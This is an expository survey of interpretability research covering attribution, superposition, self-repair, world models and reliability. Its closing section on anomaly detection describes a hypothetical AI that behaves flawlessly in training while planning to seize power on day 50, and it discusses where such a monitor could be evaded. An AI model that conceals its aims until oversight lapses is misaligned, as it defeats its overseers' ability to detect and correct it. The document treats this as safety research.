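Scoring each training example by how strongly it activates the direction, without using gradients, often came close to the full method's results. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method.

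### A few examples or very many

Retraining shows that grammar, induction heads and emergent misalignment depend on the training data. Tracing them to individual examples requires that the examples be few, and for grammar the lists of influential sentences are far too long. When Dai and colleagues removed only the top 20,000 sentences for two grammatical phenomena, they caused about 60% of the damage that removing 60,000 did. Nobody has shown that removing twenty would have a noticeable effect.

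Low influence scores don't settle the matter either, because the scores of redundant examples don't sum to their joint influence. In the earlier case of a one-weight network trained on two copies of the same example, both copies end with a gradient of zero, so the formula gives each an influence of zero. That is correct for removing either copy alone, but if both were removed, the network would have learned nothing. An output whose influence is spread thinly over many documents might combine a little from each, or it might depend on having just one of many that contain the same thing.

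This ambiguity matters most for facts, which are the outputs most likely to trace back to a few examples. Ruis and colleagues sometimes found the answer to a question in several of that question's top documents, so removing any one of them might have changed little. *Under the Influence* describes an attempt to remove all such sources. For every fact the full model had learned, the researchers deleted the sentences that named both halves of the fact, along with many that named only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

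That doesn't prove that the model learned facts from unrelated text. The search for names may have missed some sentences, and the test was multiple choice. Deleting sentences about Warsaw, for instance, can make the model less likely to choose Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to choose Prague.

Any list of responsible examples also depends on the method that produced it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. Some used gradients, while others used internal activations, similarity of meaning or shared words. Different kinds of method agreed little in their overall rankings, and the amount of agreement varied by task. A short list from a single method is therefore weak evidence that an output depends on those examples, unless retraining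 the model without them confirms it.

Grammar and induction heads depend mainly on large groups of training examples. Many of these examples can replace one another, and some look nothing like what the model produces. It is not yet known whether the same is true of facts.

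## How to explain an output that no single component produces

Researchers can divide a network into parts in many ways, and whether any part matches a training example can depend on how they do it. Suppose a signal x is 1 for one training input and 0 for all others, and a signal y does the same for a second input. Two neurons without ReLU carry both signals in mixed form:

a = (x + y)/√2 and b = (x − y)/√2

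Both activations are 0.71 for the first input. For the second, a is 0.71 and b is −0.71. Each neuron responds equally strongly to both inputs, so neither stores an example. But (a + b)/√2 equals x, so a direction in activation space that weights the two neurons equally responds only to the first input, and a search through single neurons would miss it.

Matches are too easy to find when researchers can choose any direction. If an input's activations lie outside the convex hull of the activations for all other inputs, the activation along some direction exceeds a threshold for that input alone. With 30 activations from an image network, most test images lie outside the hull of the training images, so each of them has a direction that responds to it and to no training image. That direction would seem to "store" an image the network never trained on. A matching direction is therefore not evidence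 of storage, and researchers need some other reason to regard a direction as a real part of the network.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Sometimes a network represents more features than it has neurons, so no choice of directions at right angles can give each feature its own unit. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this kind of superposition with colours. Two neurons can represent red, green and blue as three directions 120 degrees apart:

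red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

We can read the colours back by taking the dot product of the activations with each direction and replacing negative results with zero. Pure red gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the reading is exact. Red and green together give 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the colours are right but at half strength. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so all three results are zero.

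Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how few for a model in which each feature is either on or off. If d neurons carry n features in well-spread directions, this kind of reading usually finds the right features when up to about d/log n of them, chosen at random, are active. It is guaranteed to work for every possible combination only up to about √d active features. For 10,000 neurons and a million features, these numbers are roughly 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

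These theorems assume that the directions are known. To find them in a trained network, researchers often train a second network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the first network's activations h as a sum:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

Each v is a feature's learned direction, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training penalises both errors in the sum and feature activity, so few features are active for any one input. In the opening example, the activity penalty favours x and y over a and b, because with x and y each input needs one active feature instead of two.

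Sparse autoencoders have found many features that people can recognise, but a sparse description can still be uninformative. An autoencoder with one feature for every training input could describe each one perfectly with a single active feature. Every feature would match a training example, even if the network had learned a general rule. Such a description would usually fail on held-out inputs, so researchers should test it on them.

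Another problem is that a network doesn't represent everything as a single direction. It can represent numbers as points on a circle, for instance, and an autoencoder may split that circle into many separate features. The autoencoder also leaves part of the network's activity unexplained, as did the related method that Ameisen and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Even an accurately described feature may not last beyond the next layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to a model's running total. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2, so if two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and the Phi models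 did not show this pattern.

When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The researchers suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. This could explain why a feature often has to be amplified enormously before it changes a model's behaviour. It also complicates defining a match as a component being correct on its own, since a layer may promote a wrong answer that the next layer removes.

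### Splitting the weights

Sparse autoencoders split up a network's activations, whereas parameter decomposition splits up its weights. In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a parameter decomposition method that looks for components that add up to the trained weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few as possible for any one input.

The linear associator described earlier shows how such a split can reveal stored examples. No single weight came from pattern A or pattern B alone, but the grid of weights is the sum of AAᵀ/8 and BBᵀ/8. Because A and B have a dot product of zero, only the first term contributes to the output for A and only the second to the output for B, so each term stores one example.

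The grid is also the sum of (A + B)(A + B)ᵀ/16 and (A − B)(A − B)ᵀ/16. With this split, A and B each require both components, so we would reject it if we preferred few components per input. But if we tested the network on A + B and A − B instead, we would choose this split for the same reason. The components we find therefore depend on the inputs we test.

Braun and colleagues tested their method on toy networks whose mechanisms they largely knew. The method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a successor from later in 2025, reduced both problems, but its tests also used small networks. These tests don't show whether a language model's weights would split into parts that store examples.

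### Parts that back each other up

Researchers usually test the parts they choose by ablation, which can be misleading when one part can replace another. Suppose part P adds p to the right answer's logit, and part Q adds 1 − p. Normally p = 1, so Q adds nothing. If ablating P sets p to 0, Q adds 1 instead, and the logit stays the same even though P was contributing to it.

| Removed | P adds | Q adds | Total |
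|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If removing either of two parts doesn't change the output but removing both ruins it, someone who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. If both parts stored the same training example, that person would also wrongly conclude that no part stores it.

A component's direct effect is what it adds directly to the logit, and its total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate it. For P, the direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 0. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output for a different prompt.

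For layers in the middle of the network, later parts made up for about 70% of the lost logit. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before. Some layers of neurons that normally push the leading answer down also pushed it down less. This compensation occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches parts off at random during training and had been one earlier explanation.

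*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss.

By one estimate, perhaps 30% of this self-repair comes from the rescaling step before the logits. That step divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, of which one head supplies 0.5. If removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller, the remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.8. The logit falls by only 0.2 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed.

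### Backups or counterweights

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John", initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects.

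Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact network. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once with the three main heads removed, and look for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. But the researcher must already know which main heads to remove, so the method cannot find a backup for an unidentified component.

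Such parts don't have to switch on when another part fails. In the table above, Q always computes 1 − p. It adds 1 to the answer and subtracts whatever P adds, so removing P only removes the subtraction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair generally works this way, and they call parts that oppose another part "counterweights".

Researchers tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the evidence for the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to the values for the opposite verdict. A part that switches on at some threshold should respond abruptly, while a counterweight should respond in proportion.

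Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable proportional response, with 52 opposing the main neurons and 16 reinforcing them. Straight lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the responses at two others fairly well. But the researchers had chosen components that visibly promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold for others. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggested for single heads.

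Components that suppress an answer can compensate for the loss of components that support it by suppressing it less, but only until no suppression is left. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a 2026 study, illustrates this limit with Pythia-410M. Its researchers removed ten attention heads that retrieve information, one after another. Other heads normally suppress the copied answer, and their suppression had almost disappeared by the tenth removal.

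### Neurons as slices of an area

A list of components and their effects may not explain why the combined output is right. In the nine-neuron network that adds modulo 7, the errors cancel because the phases are evenly spaced, which is a property of the group and not of any single neuron. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained a larger group in a similar way in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied a small transformer that adds modulo 59 and has 512 ReLU neurons.

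The neurons again fall into groups that share a frequency. Within a group, a neuron with phase φ adds to the score of answer c in proportion to

h(φ) = ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ)

where a and b are now the two numbers to be added and k is the frequency multiplied by 2π/59. With infinitely many neurons, whose phases covered the whole circle, their sum would be the area under this curve. That area has a simple formula:

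∫ h(φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))

The area is largest when c is the right answer. Because the network has a limited number of neurons, it approximates the area with rectangles, as in a school calculus exercise. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights sets the width. A single rectangle is a poor guide to the whole area, but the rectangles together come close to it. On average, the scores were within 3% to 5% of the ideal.

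Yip and colleagues also derived a limit on this error without running the network on all 3,481 pairs. Because the curve's slope never exceeds 2, its height within a rectangle can differ from the rectangle's by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases gives a limit that holds for every input. For the network's four frequencies, the limit was 48% to 70% of the average area. This is much larger than the actual error because the calculation adds up the rectangles' errors as if they all had the same sign, but in the network many of them offset one another.

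The explanation fits many networks of this kind, but not all. The researchers trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. In those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the groups.

A full explanation of the network also has to include the small waves left over in each neuron. When the two numbers are certain distances apart, the main wave barely separates the right answer from the others. About 84% of the neurons also have a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, and this wave supports the right answer in exactly those cases.

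### Proving a minimum accuracy

An explanation can also be the basis of a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head and no neurons. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to.

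Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all 17 million possible inputs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for three of their proofs.

| Proof | Explanation used | Calculations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | None: run the network on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Medium | The output combines separate paths through the network, so simpler inputs can stand in for the rest | About 34 million | 95.31% |
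| Short | Also, attention rises steadily with the size of the number | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are really right 99.92% of the time. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they count every input they cannot verify as wrong.

Unless a proof checks the network's output on every input, it must assume that whatever it leaves unexplained has the worst possible effect. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each raise or lower a wrong answer's score by up to 0.1. Their actual effects may nearly cancel, but unless the explanation shows why, the proof must allow for a total increase of 1.

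Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified several of the network's weight matrices separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

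The proven accuracy can therefore measure the quality of an explanation. Among short proofs of similar length, the proven accuracy was higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. They are a demanding test when an output depends on cancelling errors, because the explanation must include why the errors cancel as well as what each part does. Gross and colleagues have so far applied the method only to toy tasks.

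### What each kind of explanation predicts

We can explain an output by the training examples behind it, by what each component does, or by how a population of components works together. A good explanation should predict what the network does with held-out inputs and what happens when researchers ablate parts of it.

| Explanation | Held-out inputs | Ablations |
|---|---|---|
| By example | The answer, if one knows which training inputs the network treats as similar | Nothing directly, only the effect of removing data and retraining |
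| By component | Which components will respond, but not the answer unless one adds up their contributions | Which kinds of input will suffer, but not reliably how much |
| By population | The answer, sometimes with a limit on the error | Which combinations of components the network can lose |

Explanations by example can be exact, like the sums over training examples described earlier, but calculating those sums takes far more computation than running the network.

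Explanations by component depend on how well researchers can describe each part. In image networks, they often describe a neuron with a logical formula such as "(cat or car) and white", and score the formula by how closely the pixels that match it overlap with those that activate the neuron. There are too many formulas to try, so most searches keep only a few candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that always finds the best-scoring formula within the usual restrictions. When concepts could overlap, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the earlier search did not have the best possible score.

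A population explanation can predict that two ablations of the same size will have very different effects. Suppose the idealised addition network with squared activations has 100 neurons of one frequency, with their phases evenly spaced around the circle. If we remove every fourth neuron in order of phase, the noise from the other 75 still cancels, so every answer's score falls by a quarter and the right answer stays first.

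If we instead remove 25 neurons with neighbouring phases, the noise no longer cancels. By the formulas given earlier, the leftover noise is about 42% as large as the signal. For numbers modulo 59, this much noise ranks a wrong answer first for most sums, unless neurons of other frequencies correct it. All 100 neurons are equally important individually, so we could not predict the difference by ranking single neurons.

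Researchers have explained many of the components behind Llama3-8B's arithmetic, including the heuristic neurons, but not why they together usually support the right answer more than the wrong ones.

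## When a correct combined output can be relied on

If nobody can explain why a network's contributions add up to the right answer, the main reason to trust its next answer is its record on earlier ones. Testers can use that record to put a limit on the network's error rate if they draw their inputs at random from the same source as the inputs the network will receive in use. A network with error rate p gets all n random inputs right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a thousand tests without a mistake, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

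This calculation works equally well for a lookup table and for hundreds of neurons whose errors cancel. But it doesn't identify which inputs the remaining errors fall on, and it doesn't cover inputs from a different source. Outputs that depend on a balance between opposing contributions can be vulnerable to such inputs. Suppose contributions totalling 10 support the right answer and contributions totalling 9 oppose it. If an unfamiliar input weakens the supporting contributions by 10%, the totals are equal, although every component still behaves much as it did before.

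### Correct parts and wrong predictions

Jagged competence is strong average performance with failures on particular inputs. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) studied it in a game small enough for him to calculate every right answer.

In each round, a network sees a board of four records, and each record puts a mass of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 9 units into one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters for the prediction. A total of up to 12 makes the board low, 13 to 23 makes it neutral, and 24 or more makes it high. A hidden switch starts in the off position. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. The network has to predict the next board's category, whose probabilities depend on the switch:

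| Switch | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If the current total is 13, for example, the right prediction depends on whether the last non-neutral board was low or high. The network therefore needs the current board's category and a memory of earlier boards.

Tsiokos trained small recurrent networks, which carry information from one round to the next. On ordinary sequences, their average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that knows the current board but ignores the past. He then built sequences in which up to eight neutral boards follow a low or high one. Each network's largest error on these was about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. The two rows of the table are also 0.25 apart, so this error is as large as that caused by having the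 switch in the wrong position. These failures barely affect the average because long neutral runs are rare. The chance that eight given boards are all neutral is 1 in 65,536.

The networks also made errors on single boards. Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible sets of totals on three networks that had trained on more of the long sequences. The three networks got the category wrong on 58, 328 and 87 boards, respectively. More than 90% of these boards had a slot-1 total close to a cutoff (11 to 13 or 23 to 25), although only 4% of all boards do.

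Other networks also learned to report the five totals as a second output. They got all five right on 79% to 84% of boards, but still misread 473 to 815 boards in their predictions. For most of the misread boards (326 of 473, 617 of 648 and 770 of 815), the totals the network reported put slot 1 in the right category, so the network had computed what it needed but its prediction did not reflect it.

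Tsiokos tested this explanation by feeding the reported totals into the prediction. In a matched comparison, misreadings fell from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39, or by a factor of 2.8 to 17. With a frozen copy of the totals output, they fell by a factor of 1.3 to 11. None of the connected networks met all of the study's criteria for reliable prediction, and one still had an error of 0.251 on a long sequence.

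Even exact totals did not always prevent errors. The three networks with a separate input unit for each possible total misread 0, 0 and 2 boards, and only one of them met every criterion. Networks that received the same totals as ordinary numbers misread 317, 121 and 10. Perhaps a sharp threshold between 12 and 13 was hard to place with that input, though Tsiokos did not test this.

A network can also lose a correct part quickly. Tsiokos took three networks that computed the total correctly for all 1,555 possible sequences of masses in one slot and trained them for one more step, on the prediction alone. They were then right on only 393, 5 and 518 of the sequences. With a tenth of the learning rate, they were still right on 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553. A test result therefore applies only to the exact version of the network that was tested.

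This single-author preprint covers one artificial game and networks of about 40,000 weights, with three runs per condition, so it can't show how often such failures occur in large models. Of the 42 sequences with large errors that Tsiokos examined, 19 had no identified cause. Llama3-8B fails in a similar way when it gets a subtraction wrong even though many heuristic neurons apply to the problem.

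### Legal turns and a faulty map

In the board game, every output could be checked against the right answer. Ordinary tests of a larger model often check something weaker, such as whether its output is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how little such a test can require, using a game in which players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is legal unless the column is full, so a program that picks columns at random without looking at the board makes legal moves more than 99% of the time.

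One experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Researchers trained transformers on sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. When given a starting point and destination that had not been paired in training, the model trained on shortest routes nearly always chose legal turns, and it found the shortest route 97% of the time.

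Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. It relies on the fact that when two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same legal moves can follow both. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The street map they drew from the second model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

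They also introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Model trained on | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

By a rough calculation, the fall from 99% to 66% means that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail. The shortest routes in training averaged about 38 turns, so at a detour rate of 1% per turn, only about a third of rides would include any detour, and about a third of rides failed.

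In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reach a different conclusion about the model trained on random walks. They found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could identify the taxi's position from the model's activations at least 90% of the time. The model also uses this information. When they changed the encoded position to a different intersection, the next turn was correct for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they substituted random intersections.

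They trace the model's illegal turns to interference. The model represents about 4,500 intersections in superposition, so the activity for one partly activates others. This does little harm while the signal for the true position is strong. Confusing intersections is also often harmless, because those with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes. But the signal becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test.

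In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the combined output was wrong even though the true intersection was still the most active one. The less active intersections together raised the score of an illegal turn. Removing their activity cut the probability of an illegal turn by 90%.

When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success under detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so a weak signal at that point in the network probably doesn't fully explain the failures there. Their defence also doesn't cover the model trained on shortest routes. Using the same method, they could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections in that model, although its routes looked almost perfect in the ordinary test.

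*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changes the test so that rides don't require planning further ahead than in training, which makes it a fairer test of the model's map. But someone who wants to use the model for longer rides needs to know how well it handles them, whatever causes its mistakes.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Predictions can be accurate for a whole class of problems and still be useless for a closely related one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

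Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict this force, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. A comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly gave the right law every time.

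The five formulas may overstate how many "laws" the model follows, because this kind of search always returns some formula, even for predictions that are merely noisy. The poor force predictions are better evidence that the model had not organised its knowledge around forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own code, and the codes for neighbouring intervals had no initial connection. After training, a weighted sum of a code's entries recovered only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinate, which is too imprecise for calculating distances.

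Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves. When a model received 100 earlier positions, its activations encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account of planetary motion, but encoded the force less precisely. When it received only two, the reverse was true. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because the current and previous positions together determine the next.

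The model with the longer view also made better predictions, so choosing by test scores would favour the model that uses ellipses. A planet orbiting a single sun follows an ellipse, but it would leave that path if another star came close. A calculation based on forces could account for the other star. Liu and colleagues speculate that models based on forces would do better in unfamiliar cases like this, but their experiments cover only ordinary orbits.

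### Identical outputs with different internals

Two networks can even give the same output for every possible input. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Plotting each neuron's activity at every pixel shows how the network builds the picture.

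One network came from Picbreeder, where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent to copy the result. They describe the second network as having a "fractured entangled representation", fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, and entangled because features that ought to be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network computes each thing once and keeps unrelated things apart.

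A network could draw a pair of matching eyes in two ways. It could compute each pixel's distance from the vertical midline and use that distance to draw one eye, so that the eye appears on both sides. Or it could draw the left and right eyes separately. The pictures would be identical, but changing one weight might widen both eyes in the first case and only one in the second.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes earlier work on Picbreeder, in which a network's neurons often correspond to recognisable parts of a face and changing a single weight tends to change the image in a meaningful way. In networks trained to copy the images, changing a weight changes the image incoherently. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a butterfly, where the copying network's activity patterns are asymmetric.

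The skull network's internal organisation has no effect on whether its pixels are right until the inputs or the weights change. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states more formally that two representations can agree on all observed data but disagree when someone intervenes. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fracture harms large models where training data are sparse, because a general principle learned in one context would not carry over to another.

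Their experiment uses tiny networks, so it does not establish this for large models. The two methods also differ in more than the use of gradient descent. Picbreeder's networks grew from smaller ones and had no fixed target, while the copies had a fixed structure and a single picture to reproduce. Kumar and colleagues say that other ways of using gradient descent might avoid the problem.

Two later studies suggest that fracture is a matter of degree. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions when the network's depth and connections fall within a narrow range. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images replace the human users. One resulting network produced a skull image that changed fairly smoothly when the researchers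 altered the network's weights, but no weight corresponded neatly to a change such as the mouth opening.

A computation can be spread over many neurons without being fractured. In the network that does modular addition, as on a clock, hundreds of neurons follow one short formula. A set of separate heuristics is closer to being fractured, since several unrelated rules may do the same job for different inputs.

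### What can be tested

How much the internals matter depends on whether people can check the behaviour they rely on. When a network affects the outside world only through answers that anyone could check, a correct output made of inaccurate contributions is as good as any other correct output. For example, a simple program can verify a proposed solution to a logic puzzle, and testers can check a prediction of what someone will say after a few minutes' thought by asking that person. Testers needn't check every answer, because any answer could be in their random sample.

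However, the check has to cover every property of the answer that matters. For example, a puzzle may have several valid solutions that lead to different results when used. Checking that the network's solution is valid does not test its choice among them.

In other cases, people can't test the behaviour itself but can test something similar. They might check the network's predictions of what a person would conclude after two weeks' thought, then use it to predict what the person would conclude after ten. The same would be true of the taxi model if its developers had tested it only on rides without detours. For a combined output, success depends on whether the contributions still balance under the new conditions. Similarity between inputs is a poor guide to that, since a ride with one detour looks much like a ride with none.

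Explaining why the errors cancel provides better evidence. The formula for the idealised addition network shows that its noise cancels for every pair of numbers, including untested pairs. For the taxi model, the finding about weak position signals indicates which untested rides are risky.

Combined outputs are hardest to rely on in cases unlike anything people can test. Suppose engineers find a direction in activation space that responds to paperclips and build a machine to maximise that response. They can check the direction on photographs, but they would learn little from this about how it responds to objects the machine might make with technology that doesn't exist yet. Similarly, anyone can test whether a network predicts people's choices accurately, but the tests wouldn't show whether its representation of what is good for people is right, because people sometimes choose badly. Averaging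 the answers of many copies wouldn't help, because they would all share any error.

### Detecting unusual computations

If people can't recognise a bad output, they might still notice that the network produced it in an unusual way. This is the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection, which Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan. His starting point is a factory that rejects any product whose measurements are far from average, without knowing in advance what a bad product looks like. The proposal is to do the same with a network's reasoning:

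1. Collect cases in which the network's behaviour was acceptable.
2. Find an explanation of why it behaved that way in those cases.
3. In use, check whether the same explanation still applies, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

Xu and Filan discussed an AI that checks the date every day and plans to seize power on day 50. If training covers only the first 40 days, the AI behaves flawlessly throughout training. But any full explanation of that behaviour has to include the fact that the check always finds a date before day 50. On day 50 that is no longer true, so a detector that tests whether the explanation still holds can raise an alarm before anyone knows what the AI is about to do.

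The same rule would also raise false alarms. An AI trained before 2024 has never seen a date in 2024, but nothing is wrong when it first sees one. For situations drawn from the same source as the trusted cases, Xu suggests collecting more trusted cases. With a million of them, he expects a false alarm in about one in a million such situations.

That seems too optimistic if there are many rare but harmless computations. Suppose 10,000 different harmless computations each appeared once in the million cases. By a standard statistical estimate, about 1% of new cases would involve a computation new to the detector.

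Situations unlike the trusted ones are harder still. Xu hopes that an AI reporter covering an unprecedented coup would use the same general methods as for other news, so the detector would not flag it. Filan objected that this depends on how broadly one describes a method. An AI in charge of an army facing a coup would have to think about quite new problems, and only a very general description would count that thinking as its usual reasoning. But a description that general would also count an AI that always waits for a chance to seize power as doing the same thing before and after the chance arrives. Xu agreed that the objection was valid.

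The choice of description is especially important for combined outputs. With thousands of components, almost every input produces a combination of activity that has never occurred before, so a detector can't just flag new combinations. Watching components one at a time would miss cases where contributions that normally cancel fail to do so. Suppose two contributions to a logit each vary with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of −0.99. Their sum then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 1.98), or about 0.14. If both are 1.5 above average on some input, neither is unusual on its own, but their sum is 3 above average, which is more than 20 of the sum's standard deviations. To catch this, a detector would have to take into account that the two contributions normally cancel.

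Such a detector might well catch the taxi model's failures late in long rides, because the signal for the true position is unusually weak there. It would be less useful for catching the boards that the network misreads near the cutoffs in Tsiokos's game. The network probably processes a total of 13 much as it does a total of 15 and ends up on the wrong side of the cutoff, so there may be nothing unusual to detect.
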